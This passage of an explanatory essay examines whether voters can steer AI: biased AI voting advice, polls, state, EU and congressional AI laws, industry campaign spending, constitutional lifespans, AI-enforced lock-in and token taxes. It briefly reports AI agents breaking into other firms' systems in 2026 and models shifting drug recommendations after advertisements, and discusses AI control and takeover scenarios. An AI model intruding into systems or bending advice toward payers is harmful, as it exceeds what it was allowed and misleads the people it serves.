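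But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as a standard matching formula did, and it hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Atkinson and Saproza say the source of such biases is extremely difficult to trace. Ordinary voting-advice websites can mislead people too. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on the Swiss site Smartvote, where small choices about the questions and the formula substantially changed the recommendations. Outsiders discovered this because they could examine each step, which they can't easily do with Gemini.

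Companies also influence how freely their models give such advice. For CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), Princeton researchers asked ChatGPT questions through the accounts of about 160 users in five states with close Senate races. Before the midterms, ChatGPT named a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. A week after the vote, when asked whom the user should have voted for, it named one in 34 of 616 answers. When it could draw on its memory of a user, its answers leaned very slightly towards the user's party.

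Personalised answers of this kind might push voters further apart, while reliance on the same few models might make their opinions more alike. The evidence for growing similarity comes mainly from writing. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites an experiment by Padmakumar and He, in which people who wrote with a model's help produced less varied content. In the simulated discussions of *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), even a model with neutral instructions moderated views, more so in like-minded groups than in mixed ones. Neither result is strong evidence about elections, because the first concerns writing and the simulated people in the second may not respond as voters would.

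Shared advice could make an election less accurate even while it improved each person's vote. In the earlier example, 101 voters who were each right 55% of the time, with independent mistakes, produced a majority that was right about 84% of the time. If they all followed one AI adviser that was right 80% of the time, each voter would be right much more often, but the majority would be right only 80% of the time because everyone would make the same mistakes.

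### Who would pay for the adviser?

Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI that actively represents their political interests. A voter who heard one system's case for a tax could ask another for the case against it. AI can also correct false beliefs. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes experiments in which a chatbot countered conspiracy theories about the shootings of Donald Trump in 2024 and Charlie Kirk in 2025 while the facts were still emerging. The participants were 1,514 Americans who believed such theories.

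Simple warnings help as well. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 policies tested, by an estimated 2 points or more. A label alone made little difference.

Competition would restore balance only if people on every side could get equally good systems. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that, even then, the companies that build them could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Some companies' models are also more persuasive than others. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

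Advertisers who pay for an AI adviser may influence its advice. Portfolio's *Észrevétlenül terelhetik a reklámok az AI gyógyszerajánlásait* (2026) reports a study in which 12 models chose drugs for patients. When the question began with a labelled advertisement for one of the drugs, the models chose that drug 47.6% of the time, up from 35.0%. Google's models shifted by 22 to 35 percentage points, and Anthropic's by −4 to +9. Political advice may work differently, but the spread suggests that developers can make a model fairly resistant to advertising.

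Users could pay for advice themselves. In the example economy, the public had more than six times its original income, so most people could probably afford it. The provider would have a reason to serve them well, but also to flatter them if they were more likely to keep subscribing to an adviser that agreed with them. A government could provide advisers for everyone, though citizens would then rely on the government for advice about whether to vote it out.

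The instructions an adviser's owner gives it may matter more than whether it is a machine. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. They preferred discussing the decision with ChatGPT to discussing it with a person, but neither conversation changed how much they gave. The AI that raised so much for Save the Children had instructions to ask for money. Someone who ran a model on their own computer could write its instructions, but the company that trained it would already have influenced how it answered.

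## How far governments have steered the AI industry so far

The record up to December 2026 is an early and fairly easy test of whether voters can steer AI. People still do most of the work and pay most of the taxes, so they have nearly all the leverage they ever had. If governments can't steer the industry now, there is little reason to expect them to do better once that leverage has gone, though even governments that can steer it now might fail then.

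### What the public wants

In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Democrats worried about the speed more than Republicans did, but about half of Republicans were worried too.

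Many Americans held these views before the summer of 2026, when AI agents from several companies broke into other firms' systems. In February, 63% already said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

People agree much less about what to do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down, that very few want to stop it, and that most think the United States must develop it faster than China. The government can't easily slow AI down and still develop it faster than China unless China slows down too. Voters also disagree about who should be in charge. In a December 2025 poll, 28% chose the industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress (Fox News, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

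### What the laws require

| Rule | Starts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a similar plan; report serious incidents within 72 hours; register with a new state office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
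| European Union, AI Act | In stages since February 2025 | Avoid banned uses; reduce serious risks from the most powerful models; later, allow human oversight of high-risk uses |

California's SB 53 places its main duties on AI developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Each must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, according to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The company decides how strict its plan is, so a developer with a lax plan can still obey the law. The state can punish a developer only for failings such as breaking its own plan, making misleading statements or not reporting an incident.

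The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear would not count, because no single incident causes it. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law does little about an automated army. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the public gets only an anonymised yearly summary, so voters may learn that something went wrong but not which company was responsible.

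New York's law is nearly the same as California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. An amendment cut its maximum fines by nine tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. OpenAI's revenue is running at nearly $70 billion a year, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), so the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

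Legislatures in both states also voted for a much stronger limit on what companies could release, but neither limit became law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed it, and SB 53 was the milder successor (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025)). New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, but it was removed when Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the bill. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection is reasonable, since there is no agreed way to measure an unreasonable risk, and the governors were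 elected just as the legislators were.

Illinois's audits address a different weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California relies on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find out whether a company is complying. Annual audits should catch more violations. But none of the three states limits how fast companies develop AI, who owns it or how many workers it replaces.

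The European Union's AI Act goes further. It bans some uses of AI, including social scoring and most live facial recognition by police in public places. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion for a company of OpenAI's size. The Commission can also require a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. However, the Act exempts military and national security uses, where citizens may lose the most leverage.

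Its rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, lending and policing, come closest to the human review in the earlier example of two rival states, because they require systems that a person can oversee and override. Most of these rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027, and the rules for AI in products such as machinery to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had proposed a delay partly because technical standards were late and partly to help European companies compete. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and that ban took effect within five months, which suggests that legislators can act fast when a harm is obvious and few large companies profit from it.

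### Why Congress has passed no law

At the start of December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended things their models do to other people.

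The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that directly addresses the direction of development. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company increases its models' abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the regulator could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Two of these texts were only days old, and neither had passed. Earlier bills had also moved slowly. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They split it up, and 11 of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

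The longest dispute has been over whether federal law should override state laws. In 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation (Common Dreams, *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, 2025). The milder June draft would, for three years, have overridden state laws on developing models but left states free to regulate how people use them. Two trade associations for technology companies supported the draft, while consumer groups and the trade union federation AFL-CIO objected to the override (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. The objectors feared that Congress would replace strong state laws with weak federal ones, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate asking it to let states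 go beyond any federal minimum. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, so opponents of the override have gained ground, though the legislation isn't finished.

President Donald Trump is a bigger obstacle. In June he signed an order asking companies to let the government test powerful models up to 30 days before release. Compliance is voluntary, and the order explicitly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing (Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026)). The White House dropped an earlier version, which allowed 90 days, over fears that it would hold back innovation while China was catching up. In September, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology (Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026)).

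On the same day, six companies signed an accord with the White House promising internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a review by an independent board committee. They have since agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord has no penalties, and NDTV Profit notes that it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply.

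Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence, which would change the direction of AI more than any other proposal. It covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or are powerful enough to overthrow the government, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The first part of that definition is a serious weakness, because today's models already outperform people at many mental tasks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) makes this objection, and reports that Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban is also closer to public opinion, since most people in polls want AI slowed and few want it stopped.

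### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and their leading investors and executives gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections (Campaign Legal Center, *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, 2026). The political group Leading the Future, whose funders include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules, and its funders include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which was published before two of Leading the Future's races were decided.

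| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of the candidates it backed were in safe seats. Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

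The most expensive fight was a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost even though more AI money was spent for him than against him, but his defeat might still frighten other legislators away from the subject.

After that race, Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million, amid strong objections from OpenAI employees. If they changed his mind, they used the same leverage that OpenAI's staff used in 2023 to help bring Altman back.

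Many voters may not have known that the advertising had anything to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one ad that praised a Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Such ads may win a candidate's gratitude without changing any voter's opinion of AI.

Campaign spending does not guarantee that a candidate will win or support the funders' policies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed. It also spent more than $4 million on a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost a seat that should have been safe. Other factors can explain much of that defeat, since the president's party usually loses midterms and voters were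 angry about prices and the war in Iran (The Straits Times' *US midterms*).

Voters had their clearest success with data centres, which 43 cities voted to restrict in November. But a city can only keep data centres off its own land, and Trump has suggested that continued opposition would push them elsewhere, including overseas. Local votes may therefore affect where companies build more than how much they build.

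Money can also be more useful for stopping a law than for winning an election. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to pass, so 41 senators can block one, as can a presidential veto. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman made the same point about the 60 votes.

Companies can also influence a law by writing the first draft. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, required no licence for outside evaluators, and overridden some state laws (The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and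 promised to rewrite it. The company was funding a campaign for stricter rules while proposing rules that its usual allies found too weak, so a split in the industry doesn't guarantee that either side represents the public.

### Does policy follow ordinary voters?

The best-known evidence on this question is about American policy in general, and comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014). Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular change in national policy. For each change, they estimated support among people with a middle income and among people richer than 90% of the population. They also scored how strongly 43 powerful interest groups supported or opposed it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

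The table shows how many percentage points the chance of a change rises as a group's support goes from its lowest level to its highest.

| | Group considered alone | All three considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | 64 | 3 |
| Affluent citizens | 81 | 76 |
| Interest groups | 59 | 56 |

Almost all of middle-income citizens' seemingly large influence disappears when Gilens and Page account for the other two groups, and the remaining 3 points could easily be due to chance. They conclude that ordinary citizens mostly get what they want when richer people want it too.

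Critics reply that middle-income and affluent people nearly always agree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, reexamined the same questions and found that majorities of both groups were on the same side of 1,594 of them, or 90%. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, finds that the original model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and shows with simulated data that such a model can underestimate the influence of ordinary citizens.

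In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015), Gilens replied to this kind of criticism that people who get what they want only because someone richer agrees have no power of their own, and would lose if the agreement ended. The critics are right that American policy is not simply rule by the rich, but Gilens's reply matters more for an automated economy. Middle-income and affluent Americans both live mainly on wages, which may be one reason they agree so often. In the earlier example, 90% of income goes to the owners of machines, and people who live on public payments could disagree sharply with those owners about how much tax the owners should pay.

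The study's affluent people are also a poor stand-in for the owners of AI companies, because they represent incomes at the 90th percentile, which was about $146,000. The figures for interest groups are probably a better guide to the influence of AI companies, though they can't be used to separate the effect of lobbying from other reasons a policy succeeds.

The study also found that even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it within four years only 43% of the time. So the lack of a federal law by December 2026 is not unusual for American government, even though about 80% of Americans say it is very important that the government keep AI under human control.

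### Slow control or none over direction?

This record can be read as showing that democratic control is slow but real, since the trend is clearly towards more of it. In 2025 Congress was debating whether to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. By the end of 2026 it had three proposals that would let the federal government block a model, and several incoming members had campaigned on regulating the industry. The White House had moved from a hands-off policy to setting dates for outside audits.

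On the other reading, the rules leave the direction of development to the companies. This is true of the American rules so far, which require companies to disclose risks and report accidents but not to slow down or build anything different. The EU can withdraw a dangerous model, but it has no say in how fast American or Chinese companies develop the next one.

Competition between states seems to have contributed to the gap at least as much as the industry's money. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN. Most of the public also wanted a slower pace. Trump refused, and one of his main reasons was the fear that China would gain an advantage. Lobbying may still have played a part, since other executives played down the danger, and a company risks little by calling for restraint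 if it expects the government to refuse.

Voters still had most of their leverage throughout this period, so losing it can't explain why the direction of AI hasn't changed. They could use it to demand a limit on the pace of AI, but this would take time to have an effect. If the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act as written in early 2027, the Commerce Secretary could soon order an emergency halt, but most of the other measures wouldn't start until the second half of 2028. Trump could veto the act, and he will be in office until January 2029.

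## How long political decisions could bind an economy run by AI

If Congress passed an AI law in 2027, a later Congress could repeal it in 2029. Voters can influence the long run only if some of their decisions last a very long time. Few political decisions have, but AI might be able to enforce a decision long after the people who made it have died or changed their minds.

### How long constitutions last

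Constitutions are a useful test of how long political decisions can bind, because their drafters usually want them to last. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) examined nearly every country's constitutions from 1789 to 2006. It counted a constitution as ended when a government suspended it, or replaced it without following its amendment procedure. Of the 792 constitutions, only 192 were still in force. The average lifespan was 17 years, and about 19% were expected to last 50 years.

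Their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives the more familiar figure of nineteen years for the median lifespan of a constitution. This is a statistical model's prediction for the whole world, and regions differ a lot. Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, averages actual lifespans and gets 43 years for Western Europe and North America, but only 15 for Latin America and the Caribbean. The 43-year average would be about three years lower without Britain's constitution, which Jones dates from 1689.

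How long a constitution lasts is only a rough guide to how long its rules last. Chile returned to democracy under an amended version of the constitution that Pinochet's dictatorship wrote in 1980, and new constitutions usually keep much of the old ones. Still, if half of all constitutions end within nineteen years, the average yearly risk of a constitution ending is about 3.6%. A constitution with an even chance of lasting a million years would need a yearly risk about 50,000 times smaller.

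Elkins and colleagues trace most of the deaths of constitutions to leaders who want more power than the constitution allows. No outside body enforces a constitution the way a court enforces a business contract, and a constitution's own judges are "long on right but short on might". Only people acting together could stop the leader, and like would-be rebels, each may wait for the others. A written text helps because everyone can see what counts as a violation, but it can't make anyone resist.

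### Lasting effects and lasting control

The effects of some institutions seem to last for centuries after the institutions end. From 1573 to 1812, Spanish rulers forced men from certain districts of what are now Peru and Bolivia to work in silver and mercury mines, under a system called the mita. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) compares these districts with similar neighbouring ones that were exempt. In the districts that sent workers, household consumption is about 25% lower today, and stunted growth in children is about 6 percentage points more common. Dell attributes this to the mita's effects on land ownership and the provision of public goods.

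In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly doubts many results of this kind. Neighbouring places tend to resemble one another, so a map of past conditions can easily seem to predict a map of present ones. When Kelly compared sets of random numbers that were similar in nearby places, standard tests greatly overstated how strongly they were linked. Simple corrections to 25 leading studies typically cut the effects by more than half and left most of the well-known results statistically insignificant. Dell's comparison of close neighbours should be less exposed to this problem than a comparison across a continent, but it could still be affected.

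Even if Dell is entirely right, the mita had lasting effects that Spanish officials did not intend and could not correct. They wanted silver, but the mita left Peruvian children shorter in the twenty-first century. Voters who want to choose civilisation's direction need their decisions to keep producing the results they intended.

### How AI could preserve a decision

A state of affairs is locked in when it has become very hard to reverse for a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a wide variety of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They make few claims about whether anyone would choose to do this.

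Suppose a country's voters want to permanently guarantee citizens a third of the income from its machines. They would need to record what they meant in enough detail to settle cases nobody had foreseen, such as whether a digital copy of a citizen's mind counts as a citizen. A written law can't do this. But the voters' representatives could discuss hundreds of hard cases with an AI system until it understood the guarantee as they did, then store the system. Later generations could restart it and ask for a ruling. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

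Copies would protect the record. If ten data centres each held a copy, and each had a 1% chance of destruction in a given year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be 1 in 10^20. This assumes that the losses are independent, but a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy every copy at once.

The guarantee would also need AI officials and police that were aligned with the intentions of the people who set it up. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure this. They expect it to be easier for an institution without serious rivals than for today's AI companies, because the institution could use AI systems no more capable than people and check them by slow, expensive methods.

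These systems would have to keep learning about a changing world, and what they learned might alter their goals. The institution could regularly reset them to an earlier state it had tested. For an important ruling, it could give several fresh copies of the original system different briefings and compare their answers. If some argument kept changing the copies' conclusions, the institution could keep its systems from encountering that argument, or even halt philosophy and technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about alignment and changing goals than about the rest of their case.

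Finally, the institution would have to survive its opponents. The paper assumes a "dominant institution", whose military and economic power nobody can challenge. It could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping into space. The table shows why this would remove the usual causes of political change.

| Cause of change | Past example | What could remove it |
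|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | No foreign power is strong enough to interfere |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed communist policy in the Soviet Union and China | AI officials do not age, and people might stop ageing too |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism spread | The institution is too far ahead for an invention to help its rivals |
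| Revolt | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop one | Loyal machines replace the soldiers |

Longer lives alone might make little difference. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if people did not age, apparently because other people end more dictatorships than old age does.

A government would not need complete security at the start to last indefinitely. MacAskill suggests that leaders who were safe for ten years could use the time to make themselves safe for another twenty, then another forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". This strategy works only if the risk of failure falls quickly. If each period carries a 10% risk, the government has a 35% chance of getting through ten of them. If the risk halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, it has about an 81% chance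 of lasting indefinitely.

### Why politics before the transition could matter most

At the historical rate, a constitution written today has about a one in three chance of lasting 30 years and hardly any chance of lasting 300. But if AI made the constitution then in force permanent 30 years from now, today's constitution would have about a one in three chance of lasting 300 years, or even 3,000, because it would only have to survive the first 30. Voters during those 30 years would have more influence over the distant future than any earlier electorate, and much more than those who voted afterward.

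MacAskill gives the example of the American founders, whose constitution has helped liberal values survive for over two centuries. If the United States wins the race to build advanced AI and AI then enforces those values, the founders will have influenced the distant future without knowing anything about AI. MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, or how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI taking control. This estimate is a personal judgement. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he names lock-in as a weak point of that argument.

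Drago and Laine's argument gives voters a reason to act early even if lock-in never happens, because they may lose their leverage as AI replaces their work. If that happens and nothing can be locked in, laws they pass now will depend on later voters who are less able to defend them. Lock-in would let early laws survive the loss of leverage, but it would also commit people to choices they made when they knew least about AI.

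### Does lock-in need a single ruler?

Goldstein and Salib reply that no institution has ever been dominant in the sense Finnveden and colleagues assume. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent one from arising. They also doubt that groups with different values would agree to give one body permanent power, since laws and contracts already let them make commitments of various lengths. They think the main question about lock-in is how a dominant institution could emerge, which is more a political question than a technological one.

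This answer works well for a country whose courts and elections still work, but it is much weaker for relations between countries, where no court or election can make a superpower give up or share power. No country has dominated the world, mainly because rivals were strong and distant lands were costly to rule. AI could weaken both obstacles, especially if one country's share of world output rose as far as Assadi suggests it might.

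Democracies may still be reluctant to conquer other countries. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to subdue its rivals. But it had few bombs at first and faced a huge Soviet army, so its restraint is weak evidence of what a democracy would do with a much larger lead.

Lock-in may not require world domination. MacAskill argues that one country could fix its own constitution in this way and keep it as long as it held a stable share of world power. Two countries could also build a treaty into their military and police AI if each could check the other's systems. And if defence became much easier than attack, no country could conquer another, so every country's rules might survive. Defenders have had such advantages before, with castles and then trenches, but attackers eventually overcame them.

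A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, asks whether several AI institutions with conflicting values would keep competing and changing. They probably would if they could still take resources from one another. Competition between states would then prevent permanent mistakes, but it would also push the world towards the evolutionary future that Assadi describes. If defence had a lasting advantage over attack, that pressure would ease, but each state could also lock in its own rules more easily.

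### Rules that protect people can also preserve mistakes

In the past, flexible rules seem to have lasted longer. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that is hard to amend. Only 14 of some 900 national constitutions have lasted a century, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). Norway's has lasted two centuries, and Ginsburg and Melton think the main reason is that it is easy to change.

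Flexible constitutions last partly because leaders who can amend them have less reason to replace them. When legislators blocked Hugo Chávez from amending Venezuela's constitution, he replaced it. But a constitution that survives through amendment can still protect the public poorly. The constitutions of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia survived, but presidents had the term limits in them changed so that they could run for re-election.

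If AI enforced a constitution, a leader like Chávez could not replace it. A rigid constitution could then last as long as a flexible one, so the historical argument for flexibility would no longer apply. Rigid rules could guarantee citizens their third of the machines' income even if a president wanted to keep it. They could also make an injustice permanent. If the United States had been able to lock in its constitution in 1800, slavery might still be legal there.

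Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise, an institution that resists every change except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes. This would protect the public's power to decide while letting it change its decisions, but someone would still have to decide who could vote. Goldstein and Salib point out that if every AI system had a vote, anyone with enough computing power could create millions of voters who shared their views. They consider limiting AI's total share of the vote or how fast AI systems can reproduce, and would prevent ordinary majorities from changing many such rules. If AI systems turned out to have interests that matter morally, a permanent limit might wrong them, and the people able to remove it would be those who benefited from it.

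For voting to correct mistakes, voters must also be able to disagree with earlier generations. MacAskill expects people will be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and probably those of their own children. If each generation made the next one agree with it, elections could continue forever without changing anything.

### The dispute over the long reflection

Toby Ord and MacAskill have proposed postponing the hardest choices until after a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what a good future would be. MacAskill thinks this could be worth doing for many centuries if it came before irreversible steps such as locking in values or settling other star systems.

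Goldstein and Salib worry that such a reflection sounds liberal but would be illiberal in practice. An economy growing at 3% a year becomes about 370 times larger in 200 years, and that would transform society while people were still debating. They argue that a society that wanted to finish reflecting first would have to stop even modest growth, and perhaps ban AI development and space settlement. If the reflection allows growth and ordinary debate, they say, liberal societies have been doing it for centuries.

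They also consider giving the task to an AI that could do millions of years' worth of thinking in an hour. People would then have to decide whether to follow its conclusions. Forcing them to do so would end democracy. If the AI had to persuade voters instead, it might fail, particularly if its conclusions were very different from what they already believed.

The objection about growth is overstated, because an economy can grow much larger without anyone taking an irreversible step. Space settlement is a harder case. Goldstein and Salib favour dividing space into private property, even if the first arrivals can keep what they claim, and expect trade to move resources to those who can use them best. MacAskill replies in effect that if star systems are easy to defend, the first claims could influence the outcome forever, even with trade.

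A long reflection would therefore require stopping every country and company from claiming territory in space early. A body that could do this for centuries would need many of the powers of a dominant institution, and it could keep finding reasons to prolong the reflection under its rule. Without such a body, one country that refused to wait could decide the outcome for everyone else. A treaty among the few countries able to settle space, covering only settlement and lasting a few decades, would need much less power to enforce but would leave much less time for reflection.

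## Institutions proposed to keep public influence

Most proposals for keeping the public in charge are far more modest than a treaty on space. They involve taxes, shares, rules for police machines and rules about who can vote, and a single country could adopt most of them within a few years. But nearly all of them face a difficulty that Kulveit and colleagues call "shifting the burden". When people use one institution to make up for another's failings, they come to rely more on the first, which may be starting to fail them too.

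If AI takes over paid work, the state can replace lost wages with public payments, but people would then rely more on a state that has less need of them. In the example economy, the government might tax all income at 30% and pay all the revenue to the public.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public's income that comes from the state | 17% | 73% |
| Share of the state's revenue that comes from wage earners | 60% | 10% |

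(The first row leaves out the money that wage earners pay in tax and then get back.)

At the start, a government that stopped the payments would cut people's income by about a sixth. Afterwards, it could cut their income by almost three quarters, while they could withhold only a tenth of the government's revenue.

The same thing can happen outside the economy. A state that protects people from manipulative AI has to decide what counts as manipulation, which gives it influence over what they read about the state. So for each proposal, it matters whom people would depend on and what they could withhold from that person or body if it let them down.

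### Taxing AI

Once the labour share collapses, taxes on wages can't fund much. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of national income:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, for example, the maximum is 46% of national income when the labour share is 60%, but less than 10% when the labour share is 10%.

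Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the use of AI. Companies usually bill for AI by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes, and the government would add a percentage to the bill. The customer's country would collect the money, so a company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its data centres abroad, and countries without AI companies of their own would still get revenue.

Counting the tokens is the hard part, because a company could under-report them, run a cheaper model than the one it declares, or hide the tokens its model uses for undisplayed reasoning. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company running the model check the reported count against its own logs. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount based on average use, much as Norway taxes oil at an official price. As a last resort, outside auditors would inspect the AI company's systems.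 Neither of the first two methods has been worked out yet, so for now the tax would require audits, the most intrusive of the three. Companies such as Google, which both build models and own the cloud, would be checking themselves. Others could run free models on their own machines, and governments might detect this only by keeping an international register of advanced chips.

The tax would also not cover most of the automation it is meant to offset. To avoid discouraging investment, Irwin and colleagues would apply it only to AI that consumers buy, so an insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would pay nothing. In the example, the public receives 270 from the owners. A 10% tax would need 2,700 of sales to raise that much, but the whole economy produces only 1,000. Most of the money would still have to come from taxes on profits or on general spending.

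A tax on computing operations would be easier to audit. Irwin and colleagues object that its revenue would halve if a company learned to do the same work with half the operations. But the tax they propose is a percentage of the price, so its revenue would also fall if competition led the company to lower its prices.

Foreign governments might try to block either tax. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, and Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries such as the European Union could resist that pressure better than one country alone. AI companies could also threaten to move their headquarters and research abroad. Irwin and colleagues would reassure them by delaying the tax until AI profits become very large, but they also want legislatures to act before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens. A legislature could do both by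 passing the tax now with a delayed start, but the companies would then have years to get it repealed before anyone received a large enough payment to want to defend it.

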